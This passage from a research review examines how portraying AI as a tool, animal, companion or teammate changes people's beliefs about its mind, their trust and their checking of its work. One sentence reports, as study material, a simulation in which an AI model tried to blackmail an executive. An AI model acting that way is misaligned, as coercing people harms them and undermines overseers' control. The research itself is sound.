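Here T is how typical a trait is of the group, H is how human it is, D is how desirable it is, and r is the correlation between two of these ratings. In an invented example, one participant's ratings of typicality and humanness correlate at 0.30, typicality and desirability at 0.60, and humanness and desirability at 0.50. The numerator is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0, so this participant credits the group with human traits only because those traits are desirable.

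In the actual data, participants linked human traits more strongly with UK nationals than with immigrants, even after controlling for how desirable the traits were. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations for the comparison with animals and 0.28 for the comparison with robots. Dislike can't explain this, because participants on average described immigrants more positively than UK nationals. The effect was strongest for undesirable traits, perhaps because people excused their own group's faults as only human.

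The underlying correlations were tiny, averaging no more than 0.08, although Vaes notes that correlations within one person's ratings are usually small. In earlier work that Vaes cites, people judged a trait to be more human after learning that it was typical of their own group. Participants may therefore have been seeing their own group as more human rather than immigrants as less human. This explanation does not obviously apply to judgments of a chatbot.

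In their 2026 review, Vaes and colleagues concede that Over exposed "an important weakness" in trait measures. A short list can't capture everything people mean by humanness, and adding a few more traits might reverse a result. Traits can also be wrong for the target. Adults rate children as less educated and rational than themselves, but this does not show that they dehumanize children. Vaes and colleagues recommend testing traits beforehand for the specific setting and target, or collecting humanness ratings from every participant, as Vaes did.

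It also describes a measure that uses no words. Participants watch a series of human faces in which a doll-like face occasionally appears, while electrodes record how strongly the brain responds to the doll-like face. A weaker response suggests that the brain distinguishes less between people and dolls. Vaes and colleagues argue that this avoids the problem of desirable traits, but it would be hard to adapt to a chatbot that has no face.

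Moral disapproval may itself sometimes be a way of denying humanity. In *‘They’re Not True Humans’*, Phillips proposes that people use "human" both for a biological species and for anyone deeply committed to doing right. In one experiment, 413 people read about a man or an alien who was either good or evil, then rated how natural sentences about him sounded, from 1 to 7. A sentence saying that the target was biologically human but not "a true human" averaged 4.41 for the evil man and 3.28 for the evil alien. A sentence saying that he was not biologically human but was a true human averaged 4.71 for the good alien and 3.43 for the good man. Part of each gap is trivial, because the lower-rated sentence got the target's species wrong, but the gaps also depended on whether the target was good or evil.

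Four further studies in *Normative dehumanization and the ordinary concept of a true human* (2023) found that denying humanity in this moral sense was distinct from dislike and helped predict hostility. People might likewise call a kind AI "truly human" without believing it can feel pain, so researchers studying perceived experience should ask about pain directly.

### An experiment that holds liking and danger constant

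"Machine" can suggest something reliable or heartless, and "animal" can suggest a loyal dog or a predator. An experiment that compares a lovable animal with a heartless machine can't show whether people are responding to the type of portrayal or to how appealing it is.

Brennan and colleagues ran a parole experiment that AI researchers could adapt. They gave 136 people four reports about prisoners, each using a different kind of trait to describe the prisoner, and asked them to rate their agreement with granting parole from 0 to 100.

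| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctly human traits | 78.0 | 27.9 |
| Traits shared with animals | 77.6 | 49.8 |

Whether a trait was human made almost no difference when the traits were desirable, but human traits counted against prisoners when they were undesirable. Haslam's model predicts the opposite. However, the undesirable human traits included "corrupt" and "controlling", while the undesirable shared traits included "unrefined" and "stupid", and a corrupt prisoner may seem more likely to reoffend than an unrefined one. The experiment controlled for how desirable the traits were but not for how dangerous they made a prisoner seem. An AI study would need to control for both.

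Such a study could use the household robot that knocks over a visitor, with the same accident and the same cause in every version.

| Portrayal | Favorable wording | Unfavorable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A dependable appliance that follows its program | A crude appliance that follows its program |
| Animal | Like a loyal dog, eager and easily startled | Like a surly dog, restless and easily startled |
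| Quasi-person | A considerate helper that plans ahead and worries about mistakes | A resentful helper that plans ahead and broods over mistakes |
| Self-directing machine without feeling | An impartial planner that feels nothing | A ruthless planner that feels nothing |

Half the readers of each description would learn that robots of this model injure someone about once in 100,000 hours of use, and the other half would learn that the rate is once in 1,000 hours. Each participant would read one of the resulting 16 versions.

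A separate group should rate each description for likability, danger, agency and experience, because "ruthless" sounds more dangerous than "crude" even when everyone sees the same injury figures. The researchers would then revise the wording until the four portrayals matched on likability and danger within each column but still differed in agency and experience. They should also write several descriptions of each kind, using different animals and machines, so that the result doesn't depend on people's views of one example, such as dogs.

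Participants would then say how much they trust the robot, whom they blame, whether they would switch it off and what rules they want. If their answers differ only between favorable and unfavorable wordings, or between safe and dangerous robots, the type of portrayal has no additional effect. If people blame the quasi-person more than an equally likable and dangerous animal, the difference in perceived mind becomes a much better explanation.

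The researchers would need about 175 people for each portrayal, or 700 for all four, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of them. Testing whether that difference depends on favorable wording would take roughly four times as many people, if the effect of wording on the difference were also 0.3 standard deviations.

Matching the descriptions for likability leaves out one way that real framings influence people. An advertiser who gives a robot a first name probably wants people to like it as well as to see a mind in it. To measure an advertisement's full effect, researchers would have to test it as written, alongside the matched versions.

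## What portrayals change in beliefs about an AI's mind

The experiments closest to this design compare wordings or roles for real AI systems, and none includes an animal. Their participants also already have their own pictures of AI, which limit what a new description can change.

### The metaphors people already use

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and collected over 12,000 answers in 12 months of surveys between May 2023 and August 2024. To keep out AI-written answers, they disabled pasting and discarded 276 metaphors that closely resembled ones ChatGPT had produced. After further exclusions, 11,790 answers remained.

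Software grouped the metaphors by meaning, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. The broader headings in the table are not part of the original study.

| Group | Metaphors and their share of the answers |
|---|---|
| Tools, machines and stores of information | Tool (10%), search engine (9%), robot (8%), computer (7%), library (5%), mirror (4%) |
| People and minds | Brain (10%), assistant (8%), child (4%), synthesizer, such as a chef or painter (3%), teacher (3%), friend (2%), thief (0.5%) |
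| Supernatural beings | Genie (4%), god (1%), folklore character (1%) |
| Living things | Animal (2%), plant or other life form (2%) |
| Forces and places | Future shaper (5%), unexplored realm (2%) |

The first group makes up about 43 percent of the answers and the second about 31 percent, so mechanistic and quasi-person framings would both sound familiar to many readers. Only 210 people compared AI to an animal, and their share showed no significant trend. Most of these comparisons also differ from the animalistic framing. In the published examples, participants usually described a dog learning tricks for rewards or a parrot repeating what it has heard, though one described a tame wolf that could be dangerous and another a dog that might suddenly bite.

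Cheng and colleagues also scored how humanlike, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. For humanlikeness, they had a language model estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the metaphor:

A = log{[P(he) + P(she)] / P(it)}

P is the probability of each pronoun. For example, if the probabilities for "AI is a teacher" were 0.3 for "he", 0.1 for "she" and 0.2 for "it", the ratio would be (0.3 + 0.1) / 0.2 = 2. The logarithm of 2 is above zero, so the metaphor would count as humanlike.

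To score each metaphor's warmth, the researchers turned it into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for words people associate with warmth or coldness. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a metaphor scored higher the more its numbers resembled those of the warm words. The researchers scored competence the same way.

These scores are based on the words in a metaphor and may not reflect what the person meant. "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, as did a complaint that AI has no understanding, while "Like an imaginary friend" scored as cold. Averages over hundreds of metaphors should be more reliable. On average, all 20 dominant metaphors scored as competent and all but "thief" as warm. Animal metaphors scored higher than tool metaphors on both warmth and humanlikeness, which fits Haslam's claim that people see less warmth in machines than in animals. But people often write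 affectionately about pets, so the warmth may come from the word "dog" rather than from any belief about AI.

The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period and average warmth rose by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent. Participants increasingly compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. Some of the increase in warmth and humanlike metaphors may reflect who took part, because different people answered each month. White participants made up 74 percent of the sample in May 2023 but 56 percent in February 2024, and other participants tended to give warmer and more humanlike metaphors.

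The participants also rated their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it, for example by relying on its information or sharing their feelings with it. Cheng and colleagues report that their full statistical model explained 21 percent of the variation in trust and 18 percent in willingness to adopt AI. Factors other than metaphors accounted for much of this explained variation.

| Information in the model | Trust | Willingness to adopt AI |
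|---|---|---|
| Demographics, date and use of AI | 12% | 10% |
| Added by the dominant metaphors | 3% | 2% |
| Added by warmth, competence and humanlikeness | 6% | 5% |

Warmth and competence predicted trust about equally well, and both predicted it far better than humanlikeness did. People who called AI a thief trusted it much less. The published estimates cover 19 of the metaphors but omit animals, probably because they served as the baseline.

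People who trust AI may simply choose kinder metaphors for it, so these results don't show that metaphors cause trust. Experiments on other topics suggest that a metaphor can change opinions. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people who read a description of crime as a virus favored rehabilitation over punishment more than people who read a description of it as a beast did. To test this for AI, researchers have to assign each participant a portrayal.

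### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to four groups in November 2024. One group watched a short video presenting large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as machines. The second watched a video presenting them as tools, the third watched one presenting them as companions, and the fourth watched no video.

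The videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, similar graphics and much of the same script. They differed mainly in one part, which the researchers based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behavior by physical causes, by intended function, and by beliefs and intentions. The machine video explained how a model picks the next word from a list of probable ones. The tool video covered uses such as summarizing text and gave tips for better results. In the companion video, the narrator said that models show empathy and compassion, compared talking to one with talking to a close friend, and called them "social and intelligent beings".

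The machine and tool videos portray AI as a mechanism, and the companion video portrays it as a quasi-person. After the videos, participants rated language models' capacity for 40 mental activities from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Chen and colleagues used factor analysis to sort these into cognitive, emotional and physiological capacities. Participants also answered a separate question about how humanlike the models are.

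| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Humanlikeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

Every difference except the physiological one was statistically significant. The companion video raised the models' cognitive and emotional ratings by the same amount, about half a point. Because both rose, any later change in attitudes is harder to attribute to perceived thinking or perceived feeling alone.

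The categories also don't match agency and experience exactly. The emotional group included having intentions, free will and self-awareness, which are closer to Haslam's idea of a will of one's own than to the capacity to feel. The researchers had dropped pain from the list, along with five similar items, after people in a small pilot study thought there were too many questions about sensing and feeling. So the experiment can't show whether companion viewers were more inclined to think a chatbot can suffer, the belief that matters most for moral consideration. Their ratings of the emotional items also stayed near the bottom of the scale.

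The instructions may have exaggerated the effect, because participants who saw a video had to base their ratings on both their earlier experience and what they had just learned from it. Some may have repeated what the video said, whether or not they believed it. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and the effect remained. But a viewer who has just heard that a model cares about people could easily infer other feelings from that claim without believing much of the video.

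The machine and tool videos did not reliably change beliefs about the models' mental capacities. This fits the idea that a mechanistic framing repeats what most people already think, at least about emotion, where ratings were already near the minimum. Cognitive ratings were well above the minimum, yet even an explanation of next-word prediction did not clearly lower them.

These videos did change other attitudes. People shown AI as a tool trusted the models' output more than people shown it as a companion (4.77 against 4.31 out of 7). Compared with people who saw no video, those shown AI as a tool or a machine felt more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. So a portrayal can affect trust without changing how much mind people perceive, perhaps because a video full of practical tips makes the product seem useful.

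In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the mental capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question, they saw an answer and a short explanation from an invented AI system called Theta, then chose their own answer. The researchers measured reliance by how often the two answers matched.

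Half of Theta's answers were correct, and half came with an explanation that contradicted itself. For example, one response began by saying that diving at Port Royal is possible and later mentioned a complete ban. The researchers varied the two features independently, so a contradictory answer was as likely to be right as a consistent one.

| Share of participants' answers that matched Theta's | |
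|---|---|
| No video | 75.8% |
| Machine video | 75.1% |
| Tool video | 74.4% |
| Companion video | 76.6% |
| All groups, consistent explanations | 85.2% |
| All groups, contradictory explanations | 62.3% |
| Machine video, consistent explanations | 87.3% |
| Machine video, contradictory explanations | 57.1% |

Viewers of the companion portrayal perceived more mind in language models, but overall reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups. Viewers of the machine portrayal reacted more strongly to contradictions. This would be useful when a contradiction suggests a mistake, but it could not help them find the right answers in this experiment.

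Viewers of the tool portrayal showed no such caution, so the result doesn't apply to mechanistic framings in general. Unlike a description of the model as a versatile tool, an explanation that it produces text one probable word at a time gives people a reason to expect contradictions.

### Changing the words but keeping the content

Writing that a chatbot "thinks" is a weaker portrayal than the companion video, since readers may take the word as a figure of speech. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words have an effect by themselves. Between January and May 2026, they gave American adults without a background in computer science seven or eight pages of articles about AI. The analysis covered the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine questions about the articles correctly.

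Four of the five sets of articles were neutral in tone. Two were about language models and two were about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each topic, the researchers edited the same articles into a humanlike version and a plainer one. They changed verbs that people associate with human activity, and they changed whether the AI or its users performed the action. "AI is crafting content" is humanlike in both respects, while "AI is being used to produce content" is humanlike in neither. The humanlike version also said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the plainer one said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

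Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. In one part, they read about harm involving AI, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked how responsible the user, the developer and the AI were. Other questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society, for a total of 13 outcomes. The researchers compared how much the answers changed among readers of the humanlike and plain versions.

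A conventional significance test is poorly suited to showing that wording makes no difference. It can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because the study is too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

A value of 8 means the data are eight times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has one. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of no effect at 8/9, or about 89 percent. Hou and colleagues treated values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and values above 10 as strong evidence. They treated values below one third as evidence for an effect, and values between one third and 3 as inconclusive. The table gives the results for both topics together.

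| Outcome | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.4 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.3 |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 |
| Whether AI will match doctors | 4.9 |
| Whether AI will match teachers | 1.8 |
| Preference for AI over doctors | 6.2 |
| Preference for AI over teachers | 5.9 |
| Replacement of human experts | 4.9 |
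| Replacement of human interaction | 3.8 |
| The six preceding questions combined | 9.2 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 |
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 |

Twelve of the 13 results favored no effect, and the other, about matching teachers, was inconclusive. An earlier experiment by Inie and coworkers also found that humanlike wording had no overall effect on trust.

The strength of this evidence depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a specific prediction about the size of the effect, so predicting large effects can make the result favor "no effect" even when a small effect exists. Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of one eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they repeated the analysis for each topic with expected effects half as large, only 2 of the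 13 results for language models and 3 of the 13 for recommendation systems still counted as evidence for no effect. The rest were inconclusive. The study is therefore good evidence against sizable effects of wording, but it can't rule out small ones.

Of the 815 participants, 97 read the fifth set of articles, which was openly alarming. It included a paper on catastrophic risks, a news report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after leaving Google, and an account of a simulation in which an AI model tried to blackmail an executive. Within a single session, readers' views of AI's effect on society became more negative by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favor of a change), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor of 37).

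The same articles had no clear effect on fears of losing control, but the study's measure may have hidden one. Participants answered more extreme questions after reading than before, including whether humans might one day be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among readers of the alarming articles, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other four groups. This suggests that the alarming articles did keep fears higher. The question about turning AI off also covered only people's ability to do it, not their willingness.

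In a final task, participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading the articles. Reading articles that portrayed language models as humanlike did not increase participants' use of humanlike language more than reading the plain articles did (Bayes factor of 18 for no difference). Readers of the alarming articles seemed to use more humanlike language than before, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, below the usual threshold of 3.

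### Ordering portrayals by strength

Chen and colleagues found that portrayals changed beliefs about AI and Hou and colleagues mostly did not, but they measured different beliefs. Chen's team asked about mental capacities, while Hou's team asked about responsibility, control and social effects, but not whether AI can think or feel. Humanlike verbs might have slightly increased how much mind readers attributed to AI without changing their other views. In Chen's follow-up, the companion video similarly changed beliefs about AI's mind but not overall reliance on AI.

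The portrayals also differed in strength. Hou's team changed only the wording of the articles, not their content, while Chen's companion video made claims about AI that the other videos did not. Ranking portrayals by how much information they give people about the AI could plausibly reconcile the results. The refund chatbot can illustrate each step, from weakest to strongest.

| What changes | Example | Closest evidence |
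|---|---|---|
| Word choice | The chatbot "decides on" refunds instead of "processing" them | Hou and colleagues: no sizable effect on most attitudes, perceived mind not measured |
| Assigned role | The company calls it a companion | Chen and colleagues: more perceived mind, but the video also described capacities |
| Stated capacities | The company says that it understands how customers feel | Chen and colleagues, in the same video |
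| Observed behavior | It asks a customer about their day and remembers the answer | Experiments with live chatbots |

A verb like "decides" is easy to ignore because people also say that a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating. Describing an AI by a role encourages people to assume traits that no one has mentioned. Calling it autonomous or sentient states a capacity directly, which leaves less to interpretation, although people can still doubt the claim. People can judge an AI's behavior for themselves.

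This ordering is inferred from separate experiments with different participants and questions. The middle of it is especially uncertain because the companion video both gave the model a role and stated its capacities. It also showed the model as a robot figure, while the machine and tool videos showed a plain box.

The evidence only partly supports the top of the ordering. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured 14 humanlike behaviors in chatbots, such as expressing empathy. In a study with 1,101 people, these measurements predicted how humanlike users found the chatbots. Most of the behaviors first appeared after several exchanges, so experiments that show people a single answer may underestimate their effect.

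In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with one of four versions of a chatbot. The most humanlike version had a human name and icon, wrote informally, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked follow-up questions. The least humanlike had a robot icon and stuck to facts. Participants rated the first version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but not significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

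That difference is about 10 percent of the scale, while the companion video raised humanlikeness by about 8 percent of its own scale. If behavior mattered much more than description, its effect should have been larger. One possible reason it wasn't is that both versions of the chatbot could hold a fluent conversation, which may already have shaped most of what people believed about it. In an earlier study by the same team, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with a chatbot that was instructed not to pretend to be human. Afterward, 68 percent rated it as humanlike and 75 percent as conscious. Nobody rated the chatbot without talking to it, so the study can't show how much the conversation contributed.

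"Humanlike" may also mean something different to users than to psychologists. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 23 percent mentioned the response speed, and fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, warmth or morality. A chatbot can therefore seem more humanlike because it talks more like a person, without seeming more able to feel.

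A direct test would use one chatbot, one group of participants and one set of questions about agency and experience, including pain. It would vary the wording, role, stated capacities and behavior separately. The ordering would be wrong if verbs such as "decides" raised perceived mind as much as a plain statement that the chatbot has feelings. It would also be wrong if people saw more mind in a curt chatbot labeled as a companion than in a caring one labeled as a tool, because the label would then have outweighed observed behavior, which the ordering puts at the top.

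Repeated exposure could also change the order. Hou's participants read one set of articles, whereas many people see humanlike descriptions of AI every day. If months of such language raised perceived mind more than one companion video does, the ordering would hold only for single exposures.

None of these experiments portrayed AI as an animal. If the ordering is right, letting people watch a household robot flinch at a loud noise should change their beliefs about its mind the most, saying that it feels fear should change them less, and calling it a nervous dog should change them the least.

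## Trust and reliance

A supervisor at the company with the refund chatbot could show trust in it by saying that it is reliable (a stated feeling), approving the refunds it recommends (acceptance of advice), or no longer comparing its decisions with customers' receipts (reduced checking). Only the last two bear directly on oversight, because they determine whether a mistake gets through. Disliking the chatbot doesn't help a supervisor catch its mistakes if they never check the receipts.

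People can also feel more confident without checking more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

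Many experiments measure whether people accept an AI's answers but not whether they check them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier research on AI mistakes by whether it measured skepticism, verification or reliance. Several experiments measured only reliance, including one in which a chatbot mixed false answers into its help with a quiz. Such data cannot show whether someone who accepted a false answer checked it badly or never checked it. Most research on portrayals of AI has recorded only how people say they feel about the system, not whether they accept or check its answers.

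### A talking car and a travel planner

Two older experiments suggested that humanlike or warm portrayals make people more favorable to a machine. In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest rode in the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. Ratings, heart rate and visible reactions indicated that people trusted Iris more than the plain self-driving car.

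The simulation included a crash that another driver caused. People blamed the plain self-driving car more than the ordinary car, but they blamed Iris, the humanlike self-driving car, less than the plain one. The experiment can't show which humanlike feature mattered, and a pleasant voice might calm passengers even if they don't see a mind behind it.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 260 people read a metaphor for a text-based agent and then plan a vacation with its help. They varied the metaphor's warmth and competence separately, using, for example, a toddler (warm but not very competent) and a shrewd executive (competent but cold). The agent was actually a person who did not know which metaphor the participant had read, so the quality of the help did not depend on the metaphor.

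People who had read a warm metaphor talked to the agent for longer and were more willing to cooperate with it. But after using the agent, people found it more usable and were more willing to adopt it if the metaphor had suggested low competence. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. People who expected an executive were disappointed even with a human typing the agent's replies. In a separate study, however, people who had not used the agent were more eager to try it if the metaphor suggested high competence.

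A toddler has plenty of feeling and little reason or self-control, which puts it in the same part of the grid as an animal. Portraying the agent as a toddler did not put users off, but the agent performed like a capable adult. This pleasantly surprised users, as a system as limited as its description would not. The experiment also measured usability and willingness to adopt or cooperate, which are related to trust but not the same. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, so participants had much less experience of their own to weigh against a portrayal than people have now.

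### A chatbot as God, a dog or a book

*Great Chain of Agents* (Jung, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) directly compared chatbot personas based on the "great chain of being", a traditional ranking of God, humans, animals, plants and objects. The participants were 341 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The chatbot presented itself as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, or had no persona. The dog opened with "Woof woof" and said it was "super good at finding stuff". About half the workers classified birds' beaks in pictures, and the others looked up birds' scientific classification on Wikipedia.

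Each cell in the table shows the average for the picture task, followed by the average for the Wikipedia task.

| Persona | Trust (1 to 5) | Enjoyment (1 to 5) | Mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| God | 3.67 / 3.50 | 4.07 / 3.36 | 38.3 / 28.3 |
| Trained professional | 3.72 / 3.45 | 3.75 / 3.65 | 35.2 / 20.3 |
| Dog | 3.48 / 3.70 | 3.92 / 3.74 | 23.5 / 25.2 |
| Avocado | 3.64 / 3.48 | 3.71 / 3.55 | 34.2 / 20.0 |
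| Book | 3.33 / 3.43 | 3.33 / 3.12 | 17.5 / 18.8 |
| None | 3.52 / 3.46 | 4.06 / 3.67 | 22.7 / 17.8 |

Trust did not differ significantly between the personas. The book persona had the clearest effects on other outcomes. Workers found the tasks less mentally demanding with the book than with God, the professional or the avocado. They were also less motivated, and enjoyed the work less than workers with the professional, the dog or no persona.

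The experiment could have missed moderate differences in trust. With about 57 people per persona, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about half a standard deviation (nearly half a point on the trust scale) between two personas, and a lower chance of detecting smaller gaps. The largest observed gap, averaged over both tasks, was about 0.2 points. The workers also had little to trust the chatbot with, since it assigned tasks that they then did themselves.

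The dog metaphor is not a test of the animalistic framing either, because the dog spoke fluent English and boasted about its skills. Jung and colleagues deliberately chose metaphors that people see as warm and competent. This made workers less likely to prefer one metaphor over the others, but it also excluded an animal that lacks reason and self-control.

### Product descriptions

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested the effect of wording without using a chatbot. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two AI tutors or two drones. For each pair, 954 participants read a humanlike description of one product and a plain description of the other, then chose which they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better results, or both.

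The humanlike descriptions used four kinds of language. Some said a product would "know" or "decide" things, some that it would "monitor" or "choose", some that it had "neurons", and some that it would "tell" users things. Overall, participants were no more likely to choose a product with a humanlike description.

Words about thinking were an exception in the first of the two studies. Of the 111 people who chose the recommendation system IntelliTrade for their own use, 71 had read its humanlike description. This would fit the idea that perceived agency makes a product seem more competent, but words about thinking appeared in only two of that study's eight pairs. Inie and colleagues conclude that the combination of product and wording matters more than humanlike wording in general.

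The method measures preference between two products, so it can miss distrust of both. Some participants said they had picked the lesser of two evils. Real customers could refuse both.

### Reading about an AI and talking to one

The effect of a portrayal may also depend on how people encounter the AI. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article emphasized either progress or risk. It also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

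The researchers estimated how each feature of the article changed trust on a seven-point scale. For a reader with average knowledge, use and opinions of AI, the difference from a risk-focused article with neither description was:

difference in trust = 0.43P + 0.28H + 0.48M − 0.40PH − 0.48PM

P is 1 if the article emphasized progress, H is 1 if it used humanlike wording, M is 1 if it used machine-like wording, and each is 0 otherwise. The last two terms apply only when an article emphasized progress and also used humanlike or machine-like wording. Adding the terms gives the following estimates.

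| Wording | Article about risk | Article about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Humanlike | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Machine-like wording raised trust by about half a point when the article stressed risk, but not when it stressed progress. Humanlike wording had a smaller benefit, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple outcomes. Readers worried by an article about risk may have found precision and objectivity reassuring. But calling a chatbot precise and objective also praises its competence, so the benefit may come from the praise rather than from making it seem like a machine. Describing it as a crude or rigid machine might have lowered trust.

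In the second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human portrait and a warm style, and others to InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and a factual style. Trust did not differ significantly between the two, but people felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points.

Silva Luna and colleagues found signs of two opposing influences on trust, which largely canceled out. Kai gave people a stronger sense of talking to someone, which went with higher trust in the chatbot. But among people with an equally strong sense of talking to someone, those who used Kai trusted it slightly less than those who used InfoBot trusted theirs. This analysis is partly correlational, and people who already trusted the chatbot may have felt more at ease talking to it. The two experiments also covered different topics, so their results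 may not differ only because people read in one and conversed in the other.

### Teammate, support or tool

Calling an AI a teammate can have similarly mixed effects. In one experiment, 505 American students imagined a new AI joining their work team. Half read that it was a "tool" and half that it was a "teammate". Those who read "teammate" saw more agency and more experience in the AI. Students who saw more agency expected the AI to be more useful and reliable, and those who saw more experience felt more of the trust that people place in someone who cares about them.

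The word "teammate" also had a drawback. It raised expected usefulness by 0.10 points through perceived agency, but among students who saw equal amounts of mind in the AI, it lowered expected usefulness by 0.27 points. It also led these students to expect the AI to be harder to deal with and made them less willing to use it. They may have felt threatened by an AI colleague or found the label pretentious, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

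A smaller change of label had a smaller effect. Another 485 students read about a human or an AI joining the team, labelled either "teammate" or "support". On average, they rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their ratings of its experience did not differ significantly. The label made no detectable difference for human newcomers, whom students already credited with a mind.

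Employees who come to see their AI as a teammate on their own seem more positive about it. In a survey of 751 Americans who used AI at work at least weekly, those who saw it more as a teammate also attributed more mind to it, and those who attributed more mind to it tended to trust it more. But people may see an AI as a teammate because it has worked well for them, so an employer can't necessarily produce the same attitude by calling it one.

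### Why warmth helps in some tasks and not others

How much warmth and competence matter to users depends on what could go wrong. Someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce might fear an unkind reply, and a warm manner makes that seem less likely. If the task is to calculate a tax bill, the user is worried about a wrong number, and a warm manner is no evidence that the calculation is right. A chatty style may even make an adviser seem less professional.

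Users' preferences fit this explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports three experiments, with 624 participants, on chatbots for humanlike and computer-like tasks. Participants wanted more warmth and empathy for the humanlike tasks than for the computer-like ones, but about the same amount of agency. Humanlike tasks also made them see more mind in the chatbot but trust it less. People may want more warmth from chatbots in the tasks they doubt a machine can do.

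Users' knowledge of the task may also matter. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use an AI financial adviser with varying humanlike features. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the adviser more humanlike had more confidence in its ability and therefore thought its advice less risky. People who knew a lot about finance thought the advice riskier if they found the adviser more humanlike.

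This would be a problem for oversight, because a humanlike adviser would most reassure the people least able to recognize bad advice. However, the main analysis used how humanlike each participant found the adviser, which the researchers could not assign at random. Some participants may have found the adviser more humanlike because they already trusted it.

The mind survey and the dehumanization research gave ambiguous predictions about trust in tools, quasi-persons and self-directing machines, so almost any results would have been consistent with them, including the mixed results found. These results fit at least as well with a simpler account, in which people trust systems that seem to have the qualities the task requires. Cheng and colleagues' finding that warmth and competence predict trust better than humanlikeness also supports this account.

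The one clear prediction, that people would have little trust in an AI portrayed as an animal, remains untested. Testing it would require describing a chatbot as an impulsive animal and then asking people to rely on it for something important, such as managing their savings.

### Checking the work of an AI employee

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in reliance on a chatbot's answers after their machine, tool and companion videos. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested error checking by giving managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to find mistakes in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. The instructions attributed the same drafts to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), dates it to January 2026.

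The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two aspects of accuracy:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

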